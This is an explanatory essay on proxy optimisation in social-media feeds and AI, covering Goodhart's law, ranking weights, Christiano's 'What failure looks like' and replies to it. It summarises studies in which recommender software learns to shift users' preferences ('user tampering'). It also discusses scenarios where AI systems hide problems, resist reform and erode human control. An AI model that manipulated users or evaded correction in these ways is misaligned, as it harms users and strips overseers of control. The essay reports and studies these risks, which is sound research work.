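# What the public can tell about systems that optimise proxies, and whether it leads to correction

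## Proxies, feeds and why a user finds them hard to judge

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an organisation pursues in place of the goal that matters, usually because nobody can measure the goal directly. A proxy-optimising system is any system, automated or institutional, whose operators adjust its behaviour to raise a proxy. A video site cannot observe whether an evening's viewing did the viewer any good, but it can count the minutes watched, so its engineers build software that finds videos people will keep watching. A chatbot's developer cannot check whether each answer helped, but it can collect approval ratings from users and train the chatbot to raise them. Officials in England judged schools by the number of pupils who earned a grade C or better in their GCSEs, the examinations taken at about sixteen. Schools responded by concentrating on pupils on the border between C and D,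 because a few extra marks for those pupils would raise the count.

A proxy usually tracks the goal at first, which is why somebody chose it. For example, people tend to watch for longer when they enjoy what they are watching. But after the operator has optimised heavily for the proxy, it may no longer track the goal. Whether the viewer, the chatbot's user or the parent can tell that this has happened is a separate question from whether anything changes if they can.

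### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording of the idea is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, and added that the pressure distorts the activity the indicator was supposed to monitor.

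These wordings do not explain why the relationship breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

- Regressional. The proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Anyone who selects the items with the highest proxy scores selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors, so the winners turn out worse than their scores. If the goal and the error vary equally and independently around zero, an item with a proxy score of 10 has an expected goal value of only 5. Every imperfect measure has this defect, though in this simple model a higher score still means a better item on average.
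- Extremal. The relationship held over the range where people observed it and fails outside that range. Among people who watch for half an hour a day, more minutes may well go with more enjoyment. That says little about people who watch for five hours.
- Causal. The operator acts on something that moves the measure and leaves the goal where it was. Manheim and Garrabrant give the case of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which teaches nobody anything. A video site that starts the next video automatically could add minutes in much the same way.
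- Adversarial. Other people, with aims of their own, exploit the measure.

Social media has many adversarial cases. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, and sexualised thumbnail images spread across the site. A 2019 Facebook analysis found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

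Viewers discover a misleading thumbnail within seconds of clicking on it, but they get no similar sign when they go from watching for pleasure to watching from habit. What users could be expected to notice therefore depends on how a feed gets them to watch.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Its operator may want advertising revenue, contented users or something more civic, but Narayanan explains that these goals don't help the software choose which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does help, because the platform gets this feedback on every post it shows. Engagement means the actions a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

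The procedure is simple in outline. The software first narrows everything it could show to a manageable pool, typically a few hundred posts or a few thousand. For each post in the pool it predicts how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways, largely from how similar users reacted to similar posts. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

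score = (weight for a like × predicted probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × predicted probability of a reply) + …

The list of predictions can be long and rather odd. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists the chance that a user will click "Show more" and the chance that they will skip a video channel. The inputs include how many videos the user skipped in a two-hour window. YouTube's list is closer to a single term, expected watch time.

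X, formerly Twitter, published the parameters for weighing its signals in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions. It gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a report to the moderators −234 and each second of viewing 0.004. These figures come from one reader of the code, so they should be treated with some caution, but they show how the sum works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.01% chance of a report and 20 seconds of viewing. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234 + 0.08, or about 0.157. The weights apply to predictions for one viewer and not to counts of past reactions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes.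 Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for such a small probability to affect the score. The system then adjusts the score, for example by reducing it for repeated posts by one author and for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose and change the weights. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed one reading of the company's 2023 release, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. On that reading, a reply counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times as much in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan observed that the 2023 formula appeared to ignore how long a user paused over a tweet. He approved, because rewarding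 pauses promotes trashy material that people cannot help staring at. The 2026 weights do include the length of the pause. A user scrolling through the feed would have had no direct way of knowing about either change.

### An invented example with three posts

Suppose a user has three posts waiting and time to look at two. The software predicts how long the user will view each post, and for simplicity its predictions are exactly right. The next day the user rates each post from 0 to 10 for whether it was worth seeing. All the numbers are made up.

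| Post | Predicted viewing time | User's rating the next day |
|---|---|---|
| A quarrel between strangers | 90 seconds | 2 |
| A kitchen renovation | 60 seconds | 4 |
| News from a friend | 20 seconds | 9 |

If the software ranks by viewing time, the user sees the quarrel and the renovation, watches for 150 seconds and gives them an average rating of 3. If it ranks by the user's rating, the user sees the friend's news and the renovation, watches for 80 seconds and gives them an average of 6.5. Ranking by the proxy, viewing time, nearly doubles the time spent watching and cuts the average rating by more than half. The predictions are accurate and the user does watch the quarrel, so the fault lies entirely in what the operator chose to maximise.

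An operator could include the rating in the score, for example as viewing seconds plus a weight times the predicted rating. With a weight below 8, the user still sees the quarrel and the renovation. Between 8 and 15, the friend's news replaces the renovation, and the quarrel drops out only above 15. Some platforms already do something similar. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used predicted answers to survey questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

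The example would come out differently if the ratings rose with viewing time, as they probably do on many real posts. But there is evidence that the two often diverge. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues cite this remark among several internal findings. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to reflect, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order in their engagement feed, which by that standard was no better than a random one.

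A later study found that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers asked 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in two of each user's feeds, one drawn from accounts the user followed and the other selected by the algorithm. Both studies compare feeds with people's stated values, which is not quite the same as measuring whether a post did them good, because people can be glad to have read something they disagreed with.

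### Why the user cannot easily see it

The user in the example sees a quarrel and a renovation, but not the alternative feed that includes the friend's news. Without that comparison, they have little to complain about. Real feeds have far more alternatives than a feed of three posts. According to testimony from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021), 100 items can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways.

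Operators get round this by assigning some users at random to a different ranking, sometimes for years, and comparing the results. When Facebook and Instagram gave a group of users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. An individual can switch to a chronological feed where the platform offers one, but can compare it only with their memory of an earlier month, when the news and their mood were also different.

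Even with published code, users find it hard to judge their feeds. Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not use it to work out why a given tweet reached a given person. The 2026 release is much larger and came with a page where some account holders can check for labels that limit the reach of their posts. The page helps people who post, but it does not show readers the feed they would otherwise have had.

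Effects can also be slow and can change direction. Facebook once removed some quality terms, chiefly those that held back clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. These experiments measured activity rather than benefit, but if benefit changes at a similar pace, a user's first impression of a change is a poor guide to its long-term effect.

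Many effects are also small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks (a standard deviation is the usual unit for how much people differ). By the standard formula, an experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size, so one person watching their own mood could not detect it. There may simply not be much to notice. But Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading the null results as proof that platforms have no effect, because an average can hide a large effect on a few people, and experiments that change one user's feed at a time miss ranking's effects on publishers and society.

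The remaining obstacle is that the benefit itself is hard to judge. Economists distinguish goods a buyer can judge before purchase, such as a chair, from goods a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even afterwards. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers and feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased, so has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

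Users can judge some effects of a feed more easily than others. Anyone who has watched a video knows whether it was funny. It is much harder to tell whether a year of such videos left the viewer better informed, or made them lose sleep and friends. Similarly, a chatbot's user knows at once whether an answer was pleasant to read but may never learn whether it was right. Ratings given on the spot reflect what people can judge at the time, so they are better evidence of enjoyment than of benefit.

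### Exit, voice and four things a person may know

Users who come to think that a system serves them badly can press for a correction in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying or a member resigns. Voice means staying, at least for the moment, and trying to change things by complaint, protest or a vote. For a feed, exit includes deleting the app, moving to a rival or using it less. Voice ranges from pressing "not interested" to supporting a new law.

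Operators notice exit automatically, because the number of daily users is among the figures that platforms watch most closely. But a fall in that number does not show why people left or which weight to change. Users can explain the problem through voice, although this takes more effort and an operator can ignore it. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because when the customers who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

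How far either route can work depends on what people know, and "knowing about the algorithm" can mean at least four things.

1. That a system selects. The person knows that software chose and ordered the posts, and that other people see different ones. Researchers call this algorithm awareness, and some users lack even this.
2. What the system optimises. The person knows that the ranking favours, say, expected viewing time. Many people have a folk theory instead, an informal account of their own that may be right or wrong.
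3. What the system does to them. This means knowing how their mood, beliefs or use of time differ from what they would have been under another ranking. Paul Christiano's argument that failures of this sort could go largely unnoticed depends mainly on how hard this is to know.
4. What could be done about it. The person knows of a setting, a rival service, a different choice of weights or a rule that would improve matters.

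A person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An engineer may know the feed's weights exactly and not know how it affects her own evenings. A teenager who has never heard of a recommender system may be quite sure that an app makes him miserable. He can stop using the app, but he doesn't know enough to say what the operator should change.

Even users who know that a remedy exists may not use it. On most platforms, only a few percent of users touch the ranking controls, apart from the button for following an account. This does not seem to mean that the rest are content. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which later surfaced in a court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them.

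## The case that failure goes unnoticed

When a proxy diverges from a goal, people can in principle notice and choose a better proxy. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that this could work for a while and then stop. His essay describes what would happen if nobody solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He does not claim that this failure is certain. Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but the scenario in Part I, "You get what you measure", requires only systems that are very good at pursuing measurable targets.

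### How repair becomes too hard

Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. If she wants to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't help, because nothing she can observe this month would show that she had succeeded, so she has to understand the question. Similarly, the police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell how much crime they prevented, and a government can measure people's reported satisfaction more easily than whether they live good lives.

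Machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between measurable goals and those that are harder to measure. Institutions already favour measurable goals, as the English schools did with their grade Cs. If AI systems ran much of the economy and government, he thinks, companies would eventually raise their profits largely by manipulating customers. Police forces would make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and advisers would manipulate investors who wanted to do some good into thinking they had.

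People would notice the early failures, improve the proxy and ban the worst abuses, much as YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks in 2012. But each repair requires somebody to judge that the new proxy is better than the old one. This was easy in the invented feed of three posts, because the user could say the next day which posts had been worth seeing. Suppose the operator then ranks posts by these next-day ratings, and the software selects posts that earn high ratings by flattering the user. To detect this, the operator needs another measure, perhaps the user's health or knowledge a year later, but many other things also affect those.

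Christiano expects such judgements to become too difficult for human reasoning as the systems grow more complex. People would then also leave the choice of proxies to trial and error, which would itself need an easily measured target. Eventually, millions of automated systems would work against any large reform because it would hurt their performance on their targets.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that people lose the ability to judge repairs. People who can recognise a better result can keep correcting a system they don't understand, just as a diner can send back a bad meal without knowing how to cook. Christiano worries about cases where nobody can tell which result is better.

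Christiano expects much of the public to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". There might be strong populist pressure for reform, but it would generally be badly directed. In terms of the four kinds of knowledge set out earlier, people would have a rough idea of what the systems did to them but little idea of what to change. A country that did hold the systems back would fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites would be unsure whether things were good or bad, because people would be getting richer for a while and the damage would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Christiano therefore doubts that people would agree at any one moment that things had gone badly wrong.

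### Genuine ambiguity and other obstacles to turning back

Christiano says little about why people could not reverse course later. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) describes five mechanisms that could stop them.

1. Competition. An organisation that gives up an AI system loses ground to others that keep theirs. Clarke's example is a police chief who realises that an algorithm for predicting crime produces perverse results, but whose crime figures and career would suffer without it.
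2. Regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke points to the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government in 2019.
3. Genuine ambiguity. Reasonable people disagree about whether the systems do more good than harm.
4. Dependency. Society comes to rely on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. If most doctors were AI systems, for example, most medical schools for humans would probably close.
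5. Opposition. The systems hide the problem, or resist changes that would lower their scores.

Clarke thinks that competition, capture and ambiguity would delay a response, while dependency and opposition could make the loss of control permanent.

Ambiguity most directly affects whether people can tell that something is wrong. The systems raise whatever people have chosen to measure, so anyone who thinks all is well can cite plenty of figures, while critics may have only a feeling that the world could be better. Suppose a country hands its small claims to an automated judge. Cases finish sooner, costs fall and most litigants say they are satisfied. A critic who believes the rulings have become less just has no comparable figure, partly because nobody ever agreed on how to measure justice. The critic may also be wrong. Clarke points out that this uncertainty makes competition harder to restrain,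 since organisations that disagree about how serious a problem is are unlikely to agree on a joint sacrifice to solve it.

Clarke's policing example turned out to be ambiguous. He had said the algorithms were biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments under the essay whether people would, on reflection, choose higher crime and costs with only human bias over lower crime and costs with algorithmic bias. Clarke called this a good point he had not considered, though he worried that accepting one such algorithm might entrench others.

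The critics' disadvantage need not last, however. A survey that asks households whether they have been robbed gives figures that the police cannot improve by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Clarke offers climate change as a precedent for harmful ambiguity, because scientists did not agree until the 1990s that human emissions contributed to it, and he thinks this probably delayed action. But they did agree once enough evidence had built up. Ambiguity is a lasting obstacle only where nobody can collect independent evidence, or where people no longer trust it.

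Clarke expects AI to make agreement harder. Language models and faked videos could produce a great deal of misinformation, which could split people's attention among so many questions that they could not act together on one, even if it convinced nobody of a falsehood. He also considers echo chambers, groups whose members rarely encounter a reasonable version of an opposing view. If recommender systems have isolated people in this way, one group may think that automated judges serve justice while another is sure that they don't, and neither hears the other's reasons. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether recommender systems isolate people like this.

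Clarke thinks that people tend to ignore damage that builds up slowly, as with the climate, but that very fast damage could leave no time for repairs. He is unsure which is the greater problem with AI, but suspects that faster is worse because institutions move slowly even after something has alarmed them.

### Systems that change the preferences of their users

So far the argument has assumed that people keep their own standards but lack the evidence to apply them. A stronger claim is that a system can change those standards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this claim, without measurements, in a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) that Clarke quotes. According to Russell, an algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by showing them what they already like to click on. He suggests that people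 with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm would push its users towards extremes, and he names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Whether software would behave like this depends on how its engineers build it. Researchers would call the ranking formula in the previous section myopic, because it gives a post no extra credit for making the user easier to predict next month. Software that uses reinforcement learning can instead try out sequences of recommendations and learn to raise the total reward over the whole sequence, even if that means losing a few clicks now to gain more later. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. An operator could also get a similar result by accident, by comparing several myopic rankings over many months and keeping the one that ended with the most engagement.

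Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the effect with simulated users. They represent a user's preferences as a vector *u* and a post as a vector *x*. The post's value to the user is the product *u·x*, which is high when the post matches the user's tastes. Users usually choose posts they value, with some randomness:

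probability of choosing *x* ∝ (share of *x* among the posts on offer) × e^(β *u·x*)

A higher β makes the user more predictable. A user choosing between two equally common posts, one worth 1 and the other 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. In the simulation, tastes lie on a circle, and β peaks at 1 for users at 80° and at 4 for users at 270°. All users start near 130°. As they use the feed, they drift towards tastes they expect it to satisfy. A recommender can therefore gain engagement by moving them to a region where they choose more predictably.

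The researchers scored each recommender by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a feed of random posts.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

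Reinforcement learning produces the feed that is best by the users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards. If these users answered a survey based on their tastes at the time, they would approve of the feed that had changed them the most. A survey would therefore not protect them, although it helped in the cases of the quarrel and the friend's news.

Still, a change in someone's tastes is not always a harm. People who learn to like jazz may be glad they did, and Carroll and colleagues say they would not want a system that keeps preferences fixed. By their own figures, their penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, which an operator who earns money from engagement would notice. This leaves engagement lower than the ordinary myopic recommender achieves, though they describe the reduction as slight.

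Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to political news. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the software's reward. They say the software could learn "user tampering" wherever this path exists and a change of opinion would raise the reward. They count it as actually doing so only if the same training would produce different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

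Their simulation has five users, from strong left to strong right, and three news sources. The software recommends 30 posts to a user. When it shows a post from the opposing side, the user becomes more attached to their own side. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the 40% to 75%, the highest value the simulation allows. Eight left-wing posts, then seven right-wing ones, then fifteen more left-wing ones would get about 15 clicks on average.

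The software learned a very similar strategy. It spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what the two left-wing users liked, and in the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts that they seldom clicked on. It then took advantage of their stronger loyalty to the left. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the software tampered with every user except the centrist.

The two simulations show that learning software can find and use an opportunity to change its users, but in both cases the researchers supplied the opportunity. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed that they knew the rule by which users choose posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become polarised by opposing posts, a rule they based on studies of social media but greatly simplified. Real users also have friends, jobs and other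 sources of news, any of which might outweigh the effect. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell's account therefore remains a plausible mechanism, but his claim about fascism goes well beyond what the simulations can support.

### Losing the power to object

Even people who understood the problem would need some way to make institutions respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and participation. As AI takes over more of the work, companies and governments could neglect people with less harm to themselves. In Hirschman's terms, exit is a weak threat to an organisation that no longer needs its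 members. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's influence in others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. This could all happen without an AI system seizing power, so there might be no single event to alert everyone.

Clarke finds a historical parallel in New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Early trade with the British made them better off, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Each tribe had a strong reason to sell land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars between tribes. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. But the Māori had fought the British in the New Zealand Wars, so many had clearly noticed what was happening. The example is better evidence that people can lose influence gradually than that they fail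 to notice the loss.

### Whether AI could help people keep up

Shah questions the assumption that human reasoning will stay about as strong as it is now while AI systems improve. He expects people to use capable AI systems to reason better, so he somewhat expects the problem in Part I to be solved by default. For instance, people might use an AI assistant to read thousands of complaints and find that a new proxy has the same fault as the old one.

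This would help only if the assistant were good at the right task. Christiano gives persuading someone as an example of an easy goal, and helping them find out what is true as an example of a hard one. If developers trained the assistant on whether people found its advice convincing, the advice could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Shah's reply therefore works best where people can check the advice against something else, such as a calculation they can follow or a result that comes soon after.

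Shah also disagrees with Clarke about how easy the systems are to inspect. Clarke wrote that people can usually see into human institutions to some extent, which is how the manipulation of CompStat, a system for tracking crime in American police departments, came to light. He thought AI would be harder to see into. Shah replied in the comments under Clarke's essay that machine-learning models are far more interpretable than people, so an institution that replaced its staff with models one at a time need not become more opaque. He accepted that a single model replacing a whole institution would probably be less interpretable than the institution.

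Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, partly because one can ask the editor. Both may be right, since engineers can record everything that happens inside a model, which nobody can do with an editor's brain, but an editor can give reasons that a reader understands, even if they are not always the true ones. Shah expected AI systems to consist of separate parts that communicate in ordinary language, which would make them easier to follow, though he admitted that his argument for expecting this was not particularly strong.

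Despite these replies, Shah did not dismiss the danger. He thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect people to lose control permanently, and that ambiguity mattered less. On his view, then, better public understanding would help less than keeping the ability to do without the systems.

### What could be checked now

Christiano expects people to correct proxies successfully at first, which makes his argument hard to test. YouTube's move away from clicks is as consistent with his argument as with a more optimistic view. Widespread unease about the direction of society is also weak evidence, since it can have many causes. But researchers could check some of the argument's more specific implications today.

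- Official figures should drift away from independent measures of the same goal, and drift furthest where organisations try hardest to raise the figures. Recorded crime and household surveys offer one such comparison.
- People who feel that a system harms them should usually be wrong about what would help. Researchers could ask users how they would change a feed, make the change for half of them at random, and compare how the two halves are doing some months later.
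- Experts should go on disagreeing about a system's effects even after good experiments. If the results bring them together, the ambiguity was only a shortage of evidence.
- As systems become more complex, faults should take longer to discover and repairs should fail more often. A record of when each fault began, when somebody noticed it and when the operator fixed it would show the trend.
- Long-horizon recommenders should make people's tastes more predictable than myopic ones do. An operator could assign users to one or the other at random for several months, then show both groups the same posts, so that a difference in their choices could not come from a difference in what was on offer.

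Researchers could also test Shah's first reply by asking people to choose between pairs of proxies from past cases, where it is already clear which proxy served the goal better, and giving half the participants an AI assistant. If the assistant improves their choices, people may be able to keep up with more complex systems. If it mainly makes them more confident, Christiano's worry looks stronger.

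## The case that people notice and correct, and that alarm is overstated

People who doubt Christiano's argument tend to give one of two reasons. Some think that people notice bad proxies and make operators replace them, while others think that the public already worries about these systems more than the evidence warrants. Many hold both opinions, but neither implies the other. Someone could believe that users would never spot a slow harm from their feeds, and also that most of the harms users do complain about are imaginary.

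### Dantzig's diet

The main precedent in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a forum post that answers Christiano, is the mathematician George Dantzig's diet. In the 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity when the choices have to stay within limits. A few years later his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals, as he recalled in *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990). He wanted to feel as full as possible on at most 1,500 calories a day. He had no direct measure of fullness, so he used a proxy, the weight of each food minus the weight of its water.

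George Dantzig had a computer plan his diet from more than 500 foods, and its first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. His wife Anne laughed, and he removed vinegar from the list. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig dissolved four in a cup of hot water, spat it out and set a limit of three. The menu after that included two pounds of bran, which Anne thought would put him in hospital, and the one after that included two pounds of molasses. Anne finally wrote her own diet for him, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

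The critic thinks people usually try a new method on everything, soon see where it fails, and stop using it there. Computers spread after 1950 without making people forget about love or justice, and the critic asks why machine learning should be different.

But the faults in Dantzig's diet became harder to spot as he corrected it. He could see from the menu that the vinegar was absurd, but he had to taste the bouillon and needed Anne's advice about the bran. A sensible-looking menu that lacked a vitamin would have been even harder to catch. The economist George Stigler had earlier looked for the cheapest adequate diet, using nine nutritional requirements. He warned that the body also needed about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025). Someone could live on a deficient diet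 for months before falling ill, and might then blame something else.

Dantzig could also read each menu before he ate anything, whereas users see what a feed shows them before anyone has judged it, so they discover its faults by experiencing them.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Christiano in the comments on the original essay. He thought a long period of partial failure would be unstable. If people had AI systems fairly well aligned with what they wanted, they would immediately use them to build better ones, and people and AI together would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users to maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine a world in which some countries lost control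 to their AI systems and others kept it.

Another commenter objected that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to improve alignment. People would then have to check its proposals, and if they could do that easily, supervising AI would not have been so hard. Shulman's reply also depends on people agreeing to act, which they may not do even with good tools. Christiano said in the same discussion that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He and Shulman disagreed mainly about what would happen if they didn't.

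### The commercial argument

A more ordinary version of the argument doesn't depend on advanced AI. A site that annoys its users will lose them, so its operator has a financial reason to find out what annoys them. Suppose misleading headlines make each user spend 10% longer on a site but drive away 2% of users every month. Total time on the site rises at first, but after five months only about 90% of the users remain, and the total is slightly lower than it was before the misleading headlines.

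A three-week test would miss the loss, just as a one-month test would have missed it in Facebook's experiment with quality terms. The argument also covers only harms that make people leave. If users sleep less because of a feed but keep coming back to it, the operator has no loss to notice.

YouTube has changed its main measure more than once. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team wanted as many views as possible, he recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. A viewer looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try other videos, and the software counted every click as a success.

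The engineers noticed that people were hopping between videos, and on 15 March 2012 they began ranking them by viewing time. Daily views fell by about 20%, though just as many people visited the site. One maker of misleading videos complained that they had to go back to work to pay the mortgage.

This was a real correction, made little more than a year after Goodrow arrived. It also suited the company, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements. YouTube (2012) told video makers that longer viewing meant happier viewers and more opportunities for revenue. The episode is therefore weak evidence that an operator would adopt a better proxy if it reduced revenue.

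Outsiders had trouble telling whether people were even watching more. YouTube's announcement reported an immediate increase in total viewing time. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* put the average at 3.95 minutes per video, up from 2.96 a year earlier, but reported total time on the site had fallen.

Viewing time also had faults. In *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow admitted that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts their viewing time as "valued" only if they give four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would rate the videos they watch.

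Even a perfect satisfaction survey would miss some inaccurate videos, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore uses human evaluators to judge whether videos are inaccurate or harmful, and trains software to copy their judgements. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules. Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

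So YouTube kept correcting, but it had to rely on judgements that were harder and harder to make, as Christiano would expect. Viewers have to reflect a little to say whether an evening's viewing was worthwhile, and if they believe a false video, they cannot report that it misled them.

Facebook's campaign against clickbait, headlines that withhold information to make people click, went less smoothly. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, reported that people surveyed preferred informative headlines 80% of the time, even though clickbait drew plenty of clicks. Facebook began ranking links partly by whether people who clicked stayed to read or came straight back, and by how many of them then liked, shared or discussed the link.

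A journalist objected at once that rewarding reading time would favour much of what his colleagues called clickbait, according to Nieman Lab. Facebook announced a very similar change in 2016 (Fortune, 2016) and another in May 2017 (Bilton, 2017). Facebook had noticed the problem early and had a reasonable remedy, but was still working on the problem three years later. Publishers had good reason to look for headlines that the latest change had missed.

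Clicks may have kept some of their importance on YouTube too. In *Clickbait Works!*, Wilson used data that YouTube released to video makers from 2018 and found that a video's click-through rate, the share of people who click when they see it offered, was by far the best predictor of the views it got from recommendations. That does not prove that YouTube still ranked by clicks, because a view begins with a click, and a video with a better title would get more views even if the software offered every video equally often.

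### Clegg's defence of Facebook

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, combined the commercial argument with the claim that critics exaggerate. He wrote *You and the Algorithm* (2021) in response to a film in which engineers turned dials to control a teenager and an article that compared Facebook to a doomsday machine. He objected that such accounts treat people as "powerless victims".

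In the fuller text that SmartCompany republished, Clegg compares the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the software ranks the resulting posts. He argues that Facebook has no financial interest in pushing people towards extreme content, because advertisers do not want to appear beside it. Several well-known brands boycotted the site in 2020 to make that point. Clegg also cites the company's surveys about which posts were worth people's time, and its 2018 decision to favour posts from friends and family even though this somewhat reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

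The incentive is real, but it covers only some of the harms that people worry about. Advertisers object to hate speech, which Clegg says made up seven or eight of every 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who saw 200 posts a day would come across it about once a week. Advertisers have much less reason to object to a harmless video that keeps somebody up until two in the morning. And Zuckerberg's remark that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what is allowed suggests that the short-term incentive was against correction, whatever the long-term one was.

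Clegg pointed out that political polarisation in some countries had begun to rise before Facebook existed, and that in the United States it had risen most among the groups least likely to use social media. This counts against social media being the main cause, but it does not rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one on particular people.

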